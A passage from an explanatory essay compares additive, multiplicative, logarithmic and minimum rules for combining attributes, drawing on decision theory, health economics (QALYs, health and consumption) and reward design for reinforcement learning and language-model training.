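The theorem does rule out some formulas. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer describe their own preferences between a farm and a city apartment, with a drive to work of either an hour or 20 minutes. With a rapid transit line nearby, they prefer the farm with the long drive to the apartment with the short one. Without the line, they prefer the apartment. Yet other things being equal, they always prefer the farm to the apartment, the short drive to the long one, and having the line to not having it. Neither a sum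 nor a product of positive factors can represent these preferences, because the line would add the same amount to both homes or multiply both by the same number, so it couldn't change which one ranks higher.

Checking every group of attributes for separability is tedious when there are many attributes. In 1968, W. M. Gorman proved that, under mild conditions, the separability of overlapping groups implies the separability of other groups formed from them, so checking a chain of overlapping pairs is enough. For example, if health and income together are separable from everything else, and so are income and leisure, then so is every other combination of the three.

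### When the attributes are people

If the columns are people, the best-known argument for a sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the theorem's three premises. First, each person ranks lotteries by their expected personal utility. Second, the social ranking, which orders prospects by how good they are overall, follows expected social utility. Third, the Pareto condition links the personal rankings to the social one, for lotteries as well as sure outcomes: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good, and if someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the first is better. It follows that social utility is the sum of personal utilities, given a suitable unit for each person, where choosing the units amounts to choosing the weights.

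Suppose two people face either a certain outcome with utilities (10, 10) or a coin toss between (20, 0) and (0, 20). Each person expects 10 either way and is indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the two prospects are equally good. If (20, 0) and (0, 20) are equally good, the toss is as good as either of them. Then (20, 0) must be as good as (10, 10), so equality has no value of its own.

The theorem is closely related to Fishburn's. Under the Pareto condition, the social ranking can depend only on each person's own lottery, which is additive independence with people in place of goods. This gives a sum of separate functions, one for each person. The functions are straight lines because each person is indifferent between a utility of 10 for sure and an even chance of 0 or 20.

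Many critics reject the earlier step that only personal utilities matter. They think an outcome can be worse because it involves a rights violation, even if everyone is indifferent to it. Those who prefer a geometric rule can accept that step, but they still have to give up one of the premises, and which one depends on when they take the geometric mean.

Suppose we apply the non-additive rule within each outcome and then average over the outcomes. The certain (10, 10) scores 10, but the coin toss scores 0 however it lands. Social choices still follow expected utility, but the Pareto condition fails for lotteries, because the toss ranks lower even though nobody prefers (10, 10) to it. Aggregating non-additively within each period and then summing over a lifetime has the same structure, with periods in place of outcomes.

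Alternatively, they can average over the outcomes first, then take the geometric mean of people's expected utilities. The toss gives each person an expected 10, so it scores 10, and the Pareto condition still holds. But (20, 0) and (0, 20) score 0 each, so the rule ranks the toss strictly above both of its possible results. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing the same third prospect into two options never changes which is preferred. Scott Garrabrant (2022) defends rules with this property in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* and gives up the axiom. One drawback is instability. After the coin lands, the score is 0, and another toss would restore it to 10, so the group will want to keep tossing unless it counts the chances people have already had.

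None of this supports adding one person's health to the same person's income. The Pareto condition is about different people's preferences between lotteries, so it has no counterpart for the attributes of one person, and the designer has to argue for additive independence directly.

### Practical advantages

A weighted sum is easy to interpret. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity, one point of correctness is worth one and a half points of brevity, whatever the scores. Under a product, that ratio changes with the scores. The same issue came up when the United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean.

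An additive utility function also takes fewer numbers to specify. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about an agent who cares about ten yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 1,024 ways, and in general each combination needs its own utility. If utility is additive, 20 numbers are enough, one for each answer to each question.

With a sum, every attribute always provides a learning signal during training. One more point of brevity adds 0.4 to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Under a product, it adds nothing when correctness is 0, and under the minimum, it adds nothing when brevity is the higher score. An agent that can't yet answer correctly can still learn to be brief from a sum, although it may learn to give brief wrong answers.

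A designer can also postpone choosing the weights. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, Wang (2026) studies how many simulator queries a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy for any weighting of m known rewards. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the number needed for a single reward is multiplied by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of m and never exceeds the number of states, apart from smaller logarithmic terms. Users with different priorities can therefore share one dataset without many more queries.

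Sums are also good approximations to many other formulas. If u is smooth, then for small changes around the current values

u(h + Δh, i + Δi) ≈ u(h, i) + uₕΔh + uᵢΔi

where uₕ and uᵢ are the marginal worths of health and income at those values. The right-hand side is a weighted sum plus a constant. For the product at (5, 5), both marginal worths are 5, so the approximation is 25 + 5(h − 5) + 5(i − 5).

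| Row | Product | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 30 | 30 |
| (6, 6) | 36 | 35 |
| (9, 9) | 81 | 65 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 25 |

A designer who makes small improvements and recalculates the weights after each one is in effect doing gradient ascent on the product itself. Fixed weights are riskier. At (9, 4), the right weights are 4 for health and 9 for income, so the old equal weights would undervalue income by more than half relative to health. The approximation also fails when periods vary widely. If half of an agent's episodes are at (9, 1) and half at (1, 9), weights calculated at the average, (5, 5), are wrong for every episode.

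Von Winterfeldt and Fischer, citing earlier studies, make the broader claim that additive models approximate other models rather well over the whole range, as long as more of an attribute is always better or always worse. That is reassuring for someone ranking a given list of cars or flats. An agent in training, however, searches for whatever scores highest, and the approximation above gives (5, 5) and (10, 0) the same score.

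### Balanced options that a weighted sum excludes

Suppose an agent has three options in each episode, with values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two attributes. A weighted sum with weight w on the first attribute and 1 − w on the second scores them 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes (4, 4) the best. Multiplying the two attributes gives (4, 4) a score of 16 and the others 0.

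The convex hull of a set of options is the set of all points reachable by averaging them, and the best option under a weighted sum always lies on the hull's outer edge. Here that edge is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies inside it. The option (4, 4) still belongs to the Pareto front, because no other option is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. But it is missing from the convex coverage set, a collection of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting. Frontiers bend inward like this when dividing effort is wasteful, for instance because each task has a large start-up cost. In an example from Wang, the balanced option does lie on the outer edge. The options, on a scale from 0 to 10, are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and (6, 6) wins for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

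A defender of the weighted sum can reply that (4, 4) isn't worth choosing, because an agent that alternates between the extremes averages (5, 5), which is better on both attributes. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the extremes gives the same expected values. Because an agent can always randomise, the frontier of expected values never bends inward.

However, the weighted sum doesn't favour alternating. With equal weights, an agent scores 5 per episode whether it alternates or chooses (10, 0) every time. With unequal weights, it scores highest by choosing the same extreme every time, as in the earlier effort example. A designer who wants (5, 5) on average has to add a constraint or use a totals-first rule.

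The average is useful only if the results of different episodes can be combined. If a research agent collects data in one episode and writes up the results in the next, for the same user, the user ends up with both. But a support chatbot serves a different customer each time. If it alternates between correct answers that are too long to read and short answers that are wrong, no customer gets a usable one. The product of the two attributes is 0 in each of these episodes, so a hundred of them total 0, while a hundred episodes scoring 4 on both attributes total 1,600.

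An additive score can favor balance within an episode. If balance matters because each attribute has diminishing returns, adding the square roots of the attributes is enough. This gives (4, 4) a score of 4, and (10, 0) and (0, 10) about 3.16 each. But if correctness is worth more when the answer is also readable, the attributes are complements, and no sum of separate functions of each attribute can represent that.

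### The default in language-model training

In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of methods for training language models, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the general approach to several rewards as combining the objectives into "a calibrated weighted sum". One of their examples is Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, whose developers added a length-based reward to the original reward with an explicit weight. Another is GLM-4.5V, a 2025 model for text and images, whose developers combined rewards across many domains and found that a weak reward signal for one capability could disrupt training in the others.

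Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people have to tune the weights by hand and that the components can push a model in conflicting directions. They treat these problems as unavoidable because they think only a weighted sum can combine correctness, safety and user preference into a single reward, but a product or a minimum also yields a single number. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call the arithmetic mean "standard" but replace it with a geometric mean to train models that design molecules, and report better results.

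## The case for multiplying the attributes

Someone who can't enjoy money while seriously ill has preferences that no sum of a health score and an income score can represent. Health economists have worked out the alternative, multiplying the attributes, in most detail. Their usual measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), scores each year's health from 0, for a state no better than death, to 1, for perfect health, and adds up the scores, so six years at 0.5 count the same as three in perfect health.

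### Health times the utility of consumption

QALYs leave out money. Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, bring it in by multiplying each year's health by the utility of that year's consumption:

U = Σₜ qₜ uₜ(cₜ)

where qₜ is the health score and cₜ is what the person spends in year t. After death q is 0, so the same formula covers lives of different lengths. The reason for multiplying is that good health lets people enjoy what they buy. An extra dollar adds q × u′(c), so at a health of 0.5 it adds half as much as it would in perfect health at the same level of spending.

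Smith and Keeney derive the formula from three assumptions. First, preferences are additively independent across years, so by Fishburn's theorem lifetime utility is a sum over years. Second, within a year, preferences between health gambles don't depend on consumption. Third, a person in a state as bad as death doesn't care how much they consume. Smith and Keeney also exclude states worse than death, because with a negative q the person would prefer consuming less to consuming more.

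Their running example is Jack, a 30-year-old professor on 60,000 dollars a year. His utility of consumption is

u(c) = 1 − e^(1 − c/10,000)

which is 0 at 10,000 dollars a year, 0.63 at 20,000 and 0.95 at 40,000, and never reaches 1. How fast it rises depends on Jack's attitude to risk. He is roughly indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of raising his yearly spending by 10,000 dollars or cutting it by 5,000.

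Jack can expect to live 44.15 more years, all in perfect health. With his likely earnings and the best plan for spending them, his expected utility is 42.18, so having limited money reduces it by the equivalent of about two healthy years. At the margin, he values one unit of utility at 195,878 dollars. This value is very sensitive to his risk tolerance. If he tolerated half as much risk, it would be 1.64 million dollars, and if he tolerated twice as much, it would be 89,718 dollars. Smith and Keeney therefore recommend careful questioning and consistency checks.

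In one example, Jack has failed to get tenure and learns at 41 that he has a cerebral aneurysm. He can have risky surgery now or leave the aneurysm untreated and face a possible rupture, which for simplicity can happen only at age 60. A disability would halve his health score and cost him $5,000 a year.

| Choice | No lasting harm | Disability | Death | Expected QALYs | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
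| Surgery at 41 | 90% | 7% | 3% | 31.95 | 29.76 |
| No surgery | 80% | 10% | 10% | 31.73 | 29.54 |

Surgery is ahead by 0.22 on both measures. Including money therefore doesn't change the decision, but it shows that Jack should pay at most $35,141 for the surgery and $234,657 for a cure with no surgical risk.

The formula also captures a disadvantage of waiting that QALYs leave out. If Jack declines surgery, he should spend more before 60 in case he doesn't live past it. If the aneurysm never ruptures, he has less left for old age. His utility is then slightly lower than after successful surgery (31.99 against 32.07, if he also gets a promotion), even though his health is the same in both cases.

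As Jack's health in some future year approaches 0, consumption in that year stops mattering, so the model implies that he should make it negative without limit and spend the proceeds in other years. Smith and Keeney concede that this extreme case stretches the realism of their model.

### When QALYs match a person's own preferences

Health services often compare treatments by their cost per QALY and ignore what patients consume. In *Life-cycle preferences over consumption and health*, Bleichrodt and Quiggin (1999) asked when this practice would agree with the preferences of a person who cares about both health and consumption over a whole life. This question led them to the same multiplicative formula that Smith and Keeney chose.

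Their argument starts from the fact that QALYs add up a score q(hₜ) for each year's health hₜ. By the uniqueness result described earlier, if the person's preferences agree with QALYs, bringing in consumption can change only the unit of these scores, which all the years share, and the zero of each year. The utility of year t must therefore be

v(c) × q(hₜ) + wₜ(cₜ)

The factor v(c) sets the shared unit, so it has to be the same in every year. The term wₜ(cₜ) sets the zero. The dead get nothing from consumption, so w has to be 0 in any year when the person is dead. But w doesn't depend on health, so it must be 0 in every other year too. That leaves

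U = Σₜ v(c) × q(hₜ)

The product follows from adding up health over time and from the fact that death makes consumption worthless, with no assumption that health and consumption reinforce each other.

Utility always rises with consumption, so v(c) is the same every year only if consumption is. When consumption varies, QALYs can rank treatments wrongly. For example, one treatment might raise health by 0.2 in a year when the utility of consumption is 1, and another by 0.3 in a year when it is 0.5. The second treatment gains more QALYs, 0.3 against 0.2. But if each year's health is weighted by that year's utility of consumption, the first is better, by 0.2 to 0.15.

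People who can borrow and save freely will choose constant consumption if they discount future utility at the interest rate. Bleichrodt and Quiggin conclude that anyone who wants QALYs to reflect patients' preferences must discount health benefits at the same rate as costs.

They also characterise the more general formula Σₜ v(cₜ)q(hₜ), in which consumption can vary. It requires four conditions:

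- Marginality is additive independence with years in place of attributes.
- Symmetry means that the order of the years makes no difference. Bleichrodt and Quiggin show how to replace it with conditions that allow discounting.
- Standard gamble invariance means that attitudes to health gambles are the same at every level of consumption. If someone on 20,000 dollars a year would rather keep mild asthma than try a treatment that might cure or worsen it, they must feel the same on 5,000.
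- The zero condition means that consumption makes no difference to the dead.

Bleichrodt and Quiggin consider the zero condition unobjectionable and standard gamble invariance reasonable. They think marginality and symmetry are the most restrictive of the four conditions, and they don't claim that people do or should satisfy them all.

The product has an uncomfortable consequence for health policy. If a year's utility is v(c) × q, the amount of consumption a person would give up per unit of extra health is

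v(c) / (v′(c) × q) = c / (ε × q)

where ε is the percentage by which v rises when consumption rises by 1%. With ε at 0.25, someone who consumes 20,000 dollars a year at a health of 0.8 would pay about 100,000 dollars per QALY. Someone who consumes twice as much would pay twice as much. The same improvement in health also adds more utility to a richer life, so a health service that maximised total utility would favour the rich. Bleichrodt and Quiggin find this ethically troubling, because many people support cost-effectiveness analysis precisely to avoid it.

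However, the conclusion that a health service should favour the rich follows from the formula only if everyone's utility is on the same scale and only total utility matters. Someone can reject both claims and still multiply health by consumption within each life.

### The zero condition

Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, show how much follows from a condition of this kind. They consider outcomes (Q, T), in which a person lives for T years in a constant state of health Q and then dies. If T is 0, the state of health can't matter, because zero years in pain are the same as zero years in comfort.

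If every state of health has the same utility when length of life is zero, then utility can't be a sum f(Q) + g(T), where Q is health and T is length of life. If it were, f(Q) + g(0) would have to be the same for every state of health, so f would be constant and health wouldn't matter at any length of life.

Getting from there to a product takes one more assumption. The simplest is risk neutrality about length of life, which means that 20 years for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 30 in the same state of health. For each state, utility is then a straight line in T:

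U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T + A(Q)

The zero condition makes all these lines meet at T = 0, so A(Q) is the same for every state. Subtracting this constant leaves V(Q) × T. This form also covers states worse than death, because a negative V(Q) means that extra years lower utility.

Miyamoto and colleagues show that standard gamble invariance, applied here to gambles on length of life, can replace the unrealistic assumption of risk neutrality. Each health state's utility curve is then a stretched, and possibly inverted, copy of a single curve W(T). The curves must still meet at T = 0, which gives V(Q) × W(T). The result extends to any number of attributes, provided that all but one have a zero level and satisfy the invariance condition.

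In health, nobody can violate the zero condition, so any evidence against the product must be evidence against standard gamble invariance. Miyamoto and colleagues describe a patient who found his health almost intolerable but wanted to live five more years to see his son graduate. Extra life was good for him up to a point and bad after it, so his curve was not a stretched copy of the curve for good health. Another study found that some patients would give up part of a long life for better health but no part of a short one, which also violates the assumption.

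Other pairs of attributes may lack a natural zero. Death makes consumption worthless, but it is much less clear that any level of consumption makes health worthless. Smith and Keeney's formula requires such a level, and they set Jack's at 10,000 dollars. A year in perfect health at that level of consumption adds nothing to his lifetime utility, as if he were dead. Likewise, a designer who multiplies correctness by brevity must accept that even the briefest wrong answer is worth no more than a rambling wrong one.

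### Between the sum and the product

A formula that Ralph Keeney published in 1974 includes both the sum and the product, along with everything in between. Let each attribute have its own utility uᵢ, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and let the overall utility u run from 0 to 1 as well. Then

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

where kᵢ is the overall utility when attribute i is at its best and the others are at their worst, and K is a constant that depends on the kᵢ.

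The formula requires mutual utility independence, which means that preferences between gambles on some attributes don't depend on the fixed values of the others. This condition is weaker than additive independence because it allows a person to care whether good values occur together.

For health and income, with separate utilities f(h) and g(i), the derivation is short. Since attitudes to income gambles are the same at every level of health, utility at a given level of health is a straight-line function of g:

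u = A(h) + B(h) × g(i)

With income at its worst, g is 0 and only A(h) remains, so A(h) = k₁f(h). With income at its best, g is 1 and utility is A(h) + B(h). This must be a straight-line function of f that rises from k₂ to 1, so it equals k₂ + (1 − k₂)f(h). Subtracting A(h) gives B(h), and putting the pieces together gives

u = k₁f + k₂g + (1 − k₁ − k₂)fg

If K is defined by K × k₁ × k₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂, this is Keeney's formula multiplied out. When K is 0, the last term disappears and u is a weighted sum. The cross-derivative is Kk₁k₂f′g′, which has the same sign as K if more health and more income are always better. So a positive K makes health and income complements, while a negative K makes a gain in either one worth less when the other is high.

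This formula fits Bacchus and Grove's example in the previous section, where the utility is 5 for health and wealth together, 2 for health alone and 1 for wealth alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.2, so K = 0.4/0.08 = 5.

The next table applies the formula to the two-year lives P, Q and R from earlier, using f = h/10, g = i/10 and the same k for both attributes. Health and income are high in the same year in P, and in different years in R.

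| k | K | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure product) | infinite | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 (sum) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.16 |

The pure product is an extreme case, in which neither attribute is worth anything when the other is at its worst. Someone might think that money improves a healthy life more than a sick one, but that health is still worth having without money. They would need something closer to the second row.

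With three or more attributes, a single K applies to every pair, so either all pairs are complements or none are. A designer can't use the formula as it stands to make health and income complements but income and leisure substitutes. The values of k and K have to come from questions about gambles.

### Whether money is worth less in ill health

If a year's utility is q × u(c), ill health lowers the marginal utility of consumption by the same proportion as it lowers q. Economists have tried to measure how health affects this marginal utility since at least 1990, and they still disagree about the direction of the effect. Leive and Sun (2025) point out in *Fit to consume* that most applied models simply add health and consumption.

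Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, used a long-running survey of older Americans to estimate how reported happiness varied with income for people in better and worse health. They concluded that money is worth less to the sick. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases lowered the marginal utility of consumption by about 11%. But when other researchers applied the same methods to similar data from other countries, the direction of the effect varied.

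Leive and Sun followed 12,742 older people in Singapore through up to 55 monthly surveys between 2015 and 2019, and built a health index from diagnoses of chronic conditions. When a person's index fell by one standard deviation, spending on everyday goods and services fell by 10%, with sharp drops in food, dining out and holidays. People with more in their medical savings accounts cut their spending by similar amounts, which suggests that the cause was a change in what people wanted rather than the cost of illness. Leive and Sun estimate that the marginal utility of consumption rises by 3.5% for each standard deviation of better health.

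The direction of the effect favours a product, but the effect is small. A plain product would match it only if a one-standard-deviation decline in health lowered q by about 3.5%. If people consider the decline much worse than that, a formula with a modest positive K would fit better, because it lets health matter a lot in itself without changing the value of money by the same proportion.

Brown, Goda and McGarry (2016), in *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility*, asked Americans to imagine an even chance of being healthy or disabled, with the costs of basic care covered, and to divide 10,000 dollars between the two possibilities. The questions about disabilities that prevent work went to about 1,300 workers under 60, and those about long-term care to about 1,500 people aged 50 to 80.

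| Imagined disability | Average share for the disabled state | Weight on consumption when disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, prevents work | 49.1% | 0.97 |
| Mental, prevents work | 44.7% | 0.81 |
| Physical, requires long-term care | 35.6% | 0.55 |
| Mental, requires long-term care | 31.9% | 0.47 |

The last column gives the value of q that would make the average answer optimal, assuming logarithmic utility and a q of 1 in good health. Brown and colleagues warn against taking such figures as precise, since the choices were hypothetical. Respondents also disagreed widely. For physical disabilities that prevent work, only a third split the money evenly, and more of the rest favoured the disabled state than the healthy one. A product in which q falls with disability can't represent respondents who favoured the disabled state. Brown and colleagues suggest repeating the question with different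 sums of money, which would test whether the effect of health is multiplicative.

Other studies find that money is worth more in ill health. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, also used hypothetical choices, and their respondents wanted more consumption when disabled than when healthy. Achou and colleagues, in *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, found that people who need care value extra money considerably more when they are cared for at home than in a nursing home.

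In *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, Kools and Knoef estimated how much extra income Europeans need after a health shock to feel as well off financially as before. They concluded that difficulty with everyday activities such as dressing or bathing raises the marginal utility of consumption by 28%, and that medical expenses don't explain the increase.

De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, applied a similar method to 17,931 Europeans aged 65 or over. On average, people in poor health needed between 2% and 18% more income to be as satisfied with their finances as they would be in good health, depending on the measure of health. Poorer people needed a larger increase, while the richest needed less income than they would in good health. De Donder and colleagues infer that ill health lowers the value of consumption for most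 people and raises it only for those at the top of the income distribution.

Two teams used the same survey, found similar average income needs, and drew opposite conclusions. If people need more income to be equally satisfied, their satisfaction at a given income has fallen. Whether an extra euro is worth more or less to them depends on the utility function. De Donder and colleagues multiply the logarithm of consumption by a factor that depends on health. Their inference requires that logarithm to be positive, which it is because they measure consumption in euros. If they measured it in units of 100,000 euros, the logarithm would be negative for most of their sample, and the same income needs would imply the opposite conclusion. Their result is therefore weak evidence for or against multiplying the attributes.

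Laboratory gambles test the cross-derivative more directly. In *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences*, Attema and colleagues found that people were correlation averse for gains in health and wealth, which counts against a plain product, but correlation seeking for losses.

Some of the conflict probably comes from differences in what money buys. Holidays and restaurant meals are less enjoyable in ill health, while a stairlift or a home help is useful only to someone who needs it. The case for multiplying consumption by health is stronger if consumption covers only things people need good health to enjoy. A designer who multiplies total income by health assumes that such goods dominate, and the evidence doesn't establish that for people in general.

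### Bad years that come together

Multiplying the attributes within each year doesn't change how the years combine. Bleichrodt and Quiggin illustrate this with two lotteries over two years, in which a good year means good health and $20,000 and a bad year means bad health and $5,000. The first lottery gives an even chance of two good years or two bad ones. The second guarantees one of each, in random order. In both lotteries, each year has an even chance of being good, so any formula that adds up the years gives both lotteries the same score. But a person might prefer the first because they dislike change, or the second because it rules out two bad years.

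Changing the per-year utility function u can't fix this, because both lotteries contain the same two kinds of year with the same probabilities. A more concave u would change how a good year and a bad year compare with two middling ones, but that isn't the comparison here.

In *Multiplicative Utilities for Health and Consumption*, Lichtendahl and Bodily (2012) propose two multiplicative formulas for lifetimes of health and consumption instead of adding utility over time. These formulas can express a dislike of bad years coming together. They had already derived a multiplicative formula for consumption alone in *Preferences for Consumption Streams* (2010).

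Keeney's formula, applied to years instead of attributes, gives a simple illustration of how this can work. For two years with utilities v₁ and v₂, let

U = v₁ + v₂ + Kv₁v₂

with K at −0.5, and let a good year be worth 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. Two good years score about 1.40 and two bad ones about 0.20, for an average of 0.80. One of each scores about 0.96, so the second lottery is better. With K at 0, both lotteries score 1.

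Lichtendahl and Bodily's formulas also differ from Smith and Keeney's in how they treat length of life. In Smith and Keeney's formula, if health, consumption and the utility function stay the same every year, utility is proportional to the number of years lived. A person is then indifferent between 20 more years for certain and an even chance of 10 or 30. Under Lichtendahl and Bodily's formulas, someone who dislikes bad years coming together can also be averse to risk over length of life.

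The drawback of this flexibility is that the value of a year depends on the other years. In the illustration, turning a bad year into a good one adds 0.76 if the other year is bad, but only 0.44 if it is good. Someone deciding how to spend this year would have to consider how well every earlier year had gone, which a lifetime-additive objective never requires.

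## The case for logarithms, diminishing returns and minimum rules

Under a product, two people in the same health gain equally from an extra point of income, even if one is poor and the other rich. Most people would expect the poor one to gain more. A designer who agrees can put each attribute through a curve f that rises more and more slowly, and add the results:

u = f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ)

Mathematicians call such a curve concave. An example is f(x) = −exp(−x), which climbs from −1 at x = 0 towards a ceiling of 0. For two rows that each total 4, it gives

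(4, 0): −e⁻⁴ − e⁰ ≈ −0.02 − 1 = −1.02

(2, 2): −e⁻² − e⁻² ≈ −0.135 − 0.135 = −0.27

The balanced row scores higher, although a plain sum would give both rows 4. The curve's slope is 1 at x = 0 and 0.018 at x = 4, so a small improvement in the neglected attribute is worth about 55 times as much as the same improvement in the other.

In f(x) = −exp(−kx), the constant k controls how sharply the curve bends. The table shows the level at which two equal attributes score the same as (4, 0).

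| k | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good balanced level | 1.801 | 1.132 | 0.675 | 0.139 |

When k is close to 0, the level is close to 2, the average of the row. As k grows, the level falls towards 0, the smaller entry, so the minimum rule is the extreme case of diminishing returns.

### Three reasons to use a logarithm

The logarithm is the best-known concave curve. People defend it with arguments about diminishing value, compounding and joint probability, but one of these arguments may apply to an attribute when the others don't.

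Diminishing value is a claim about how much people benefit. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so an extra dollar is worth ten times as much at an income of 10,000 dollars as at 100,000, and every doubling adds the same amount. One way to test this is to offer someone an even chance of doubling or halving their income. Under log utility, the gain and the loss are both 0.69, so the person is indifferent. Economists often use a wider family of curves,

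f(x) = (x^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ)

where ρ measures how fast returns diminish and the logarithm is the limit at ρ = 1. Starting from an income of 1, someone with ρ at 0.5 gains 0.83 from doubling it and loses 0.59 from halving it, so they accept the gamble. With ρ at 2, they would gain 0.5 or lose 1, so they refuse. Diminishing value is a reason to use some concave curve, but only answers to questions like this one can single out the logarithm.

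Compounding can justify logarithms without any claim about benefit. Suppose each row of a table holds a company's growth factors for one year, one for its number of customers and one for the average customer's spending. Revenue grows each year by the product of the two, and these yearly products compound. The log of final revenue is therefore the log of initial revenue plus all the logs in the table, so summing the logs ranks companies by how much their revenue grows. Summing the yearly products can give a different ranking. A company whose revenue changes by factors of 1.9 and 0.5 over two years has a higher sum (2.4) than one with factors of 1.08 and 1.2 (2.28), but its revenue falls by 5% while the other's grows by about 30%.

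The argument requires a stock that carries over from one period to the next. For example, a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances has an average factor of 1.05, but a win and a loss together turn 100 dollars into 90, so someone who keeps staking everything will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. Professional gamblers often size their bets by the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected log of wealth and rules out staking everything on this bet. But if a thousand people each bet 100 dollars once and share the results, the average of 1.05 is the right guide. An agent whose environment resets after each episode is in a similar position, because its gains and losses don't compound across episodes.

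When the attributes are themselves probabilities, adding their logarithms gives the log of a joint probability. If an answer is correct with probability p and safe with probability q, and the two are independent, it is both with probability pq, whose log is ln p + ln q. Adding these logs over several periods gives the log of the probability that every attribute holds in every period. This is the right total for a long proof, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof.

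For answers to separate customers, a designer would more likely want the expected number of good answers, which is the sum of the products pq. The two totals can rank the same options differently. If two answers are good with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the expected number of good answers is 1, and the chance that both are good is 9%. If both probabilities are 0.4, the expected number falls to 0.8, but the chance that both are good rises to 16%.

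Health and income in a given year are neither growth factors nor probabilities, so only diminishing value can justify taking their logs.

### Concave curves in gridworlds

In 2023, AI safety researchers tested several concave curves on agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards that an agent crosses square by square. Their most successful curve was ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses (negative x). It weighs losses much more heavily than gains: a gain of 3 adds 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.

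In one task, the agent had to deliver two bottles along a corridor. On each square, an agent carrying both had a one-in-ten chance of dropping and breaking one. One reward covered speed and delivery, and a second penalised bottles on the floor. The researchers compared the curve with a threshold rule, under which the agent first brought the safety reward up to a fixed level and only then considered delivery.

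After 5,000 practice episodes, both agents did the task equally well, but the agent with the curve made fewer mistakes during practice. In some runs, the threshold agent's delivery score stalled at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000. Once it held two bottles, it couldn't put one down, and any move towards the goal risked breaking one.

The researchers also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100. They expected the curve to handle this better than the threshold rule because it has no threshold to tune. In the bottle tasks, the curve did better when they rescaled the delivery reward. When they rescaled the safety reward, it beat the threshold rule in 5 of 16 comparisons and lost in 2. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the threshold rule did better overall.

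Another experiment compared this curve with −exp(−x) in a world of food, drink and gold. When the researchers raised the amount of gold per visit, the agent with the logarithm spent about 258 of 5,000 steps collecting it, and the agent with the exponential spent 40. At x = 5, the slope of ln(x + 1) is 0.17 and the slope of −exp(−x) is 0.007, so an agent with the exponential curve soon has almost no reason to collect more.

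All these agents applied the curve to their estimate of each objective's total future reward, not to the reward at each step, so the results are closer to a test of a totals-first rule than of a within-period formula.

### Enough and too much

With diminishing returns, more is always better, if only slightly. This doesn't suit attributes such as body temperature, which should stay within a target range. Biologists call the process of keeping them there homeostasis. A simple utility function for such an attribute is −(x − t)², where x is its current value and t is the target. This function is also concave, but it peaks at the target and then falls, so an agent that has reached the target has no reason to go further.

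A researcher on the gridworld experiments later proposed target ranges for most biological and emotional needs, and diminishing returns for resources such as money. A person can save money in a good year for a bad one, but can't store up body temperature. A patient who spends half the day at 34 degrees and half at 40 averages an ideal 37, so only scoring each hour separately reveals the harm. The length of a chatbot's answer probably needs a target range too, since an answer can be too short or too long.

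Combining a target for one attribute with diminishing returns for another requires care with their relative scale. Suppose a greenhouse controller scores temperature as −(x − 20)² and earnings as ln(earnings). A tenfold increase in earnings adds 2.3 and a two-degree deviation subtracts 4, so the controller would give up the increase to avoid the deviation. The designer also has to set the target correctly, because an agent with the wrong target will actively push the attribute to the wrong level. For an attribute with diminishing returns, the designer only needs to know that more is better.

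### The log-sigmoid transformation

The joint-probability argument needs probabilities, but the reward models used to train chatbots give scores that can be any number. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked out how to convert one into the other. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers an answer with reward r to one with reward s is σ(r − s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. The transformed reward is the log of the probability that this happens:

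u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

With several attributes, they add up the transformed rewards.

They take the log because of how models are usually trained. Developers usually maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(u/λ), where u is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If u is the log of the probability that the answer is good and λ is 1, the exponential undoes the log, and the new probability is proportional to the original probability times the probability that the answer is good.

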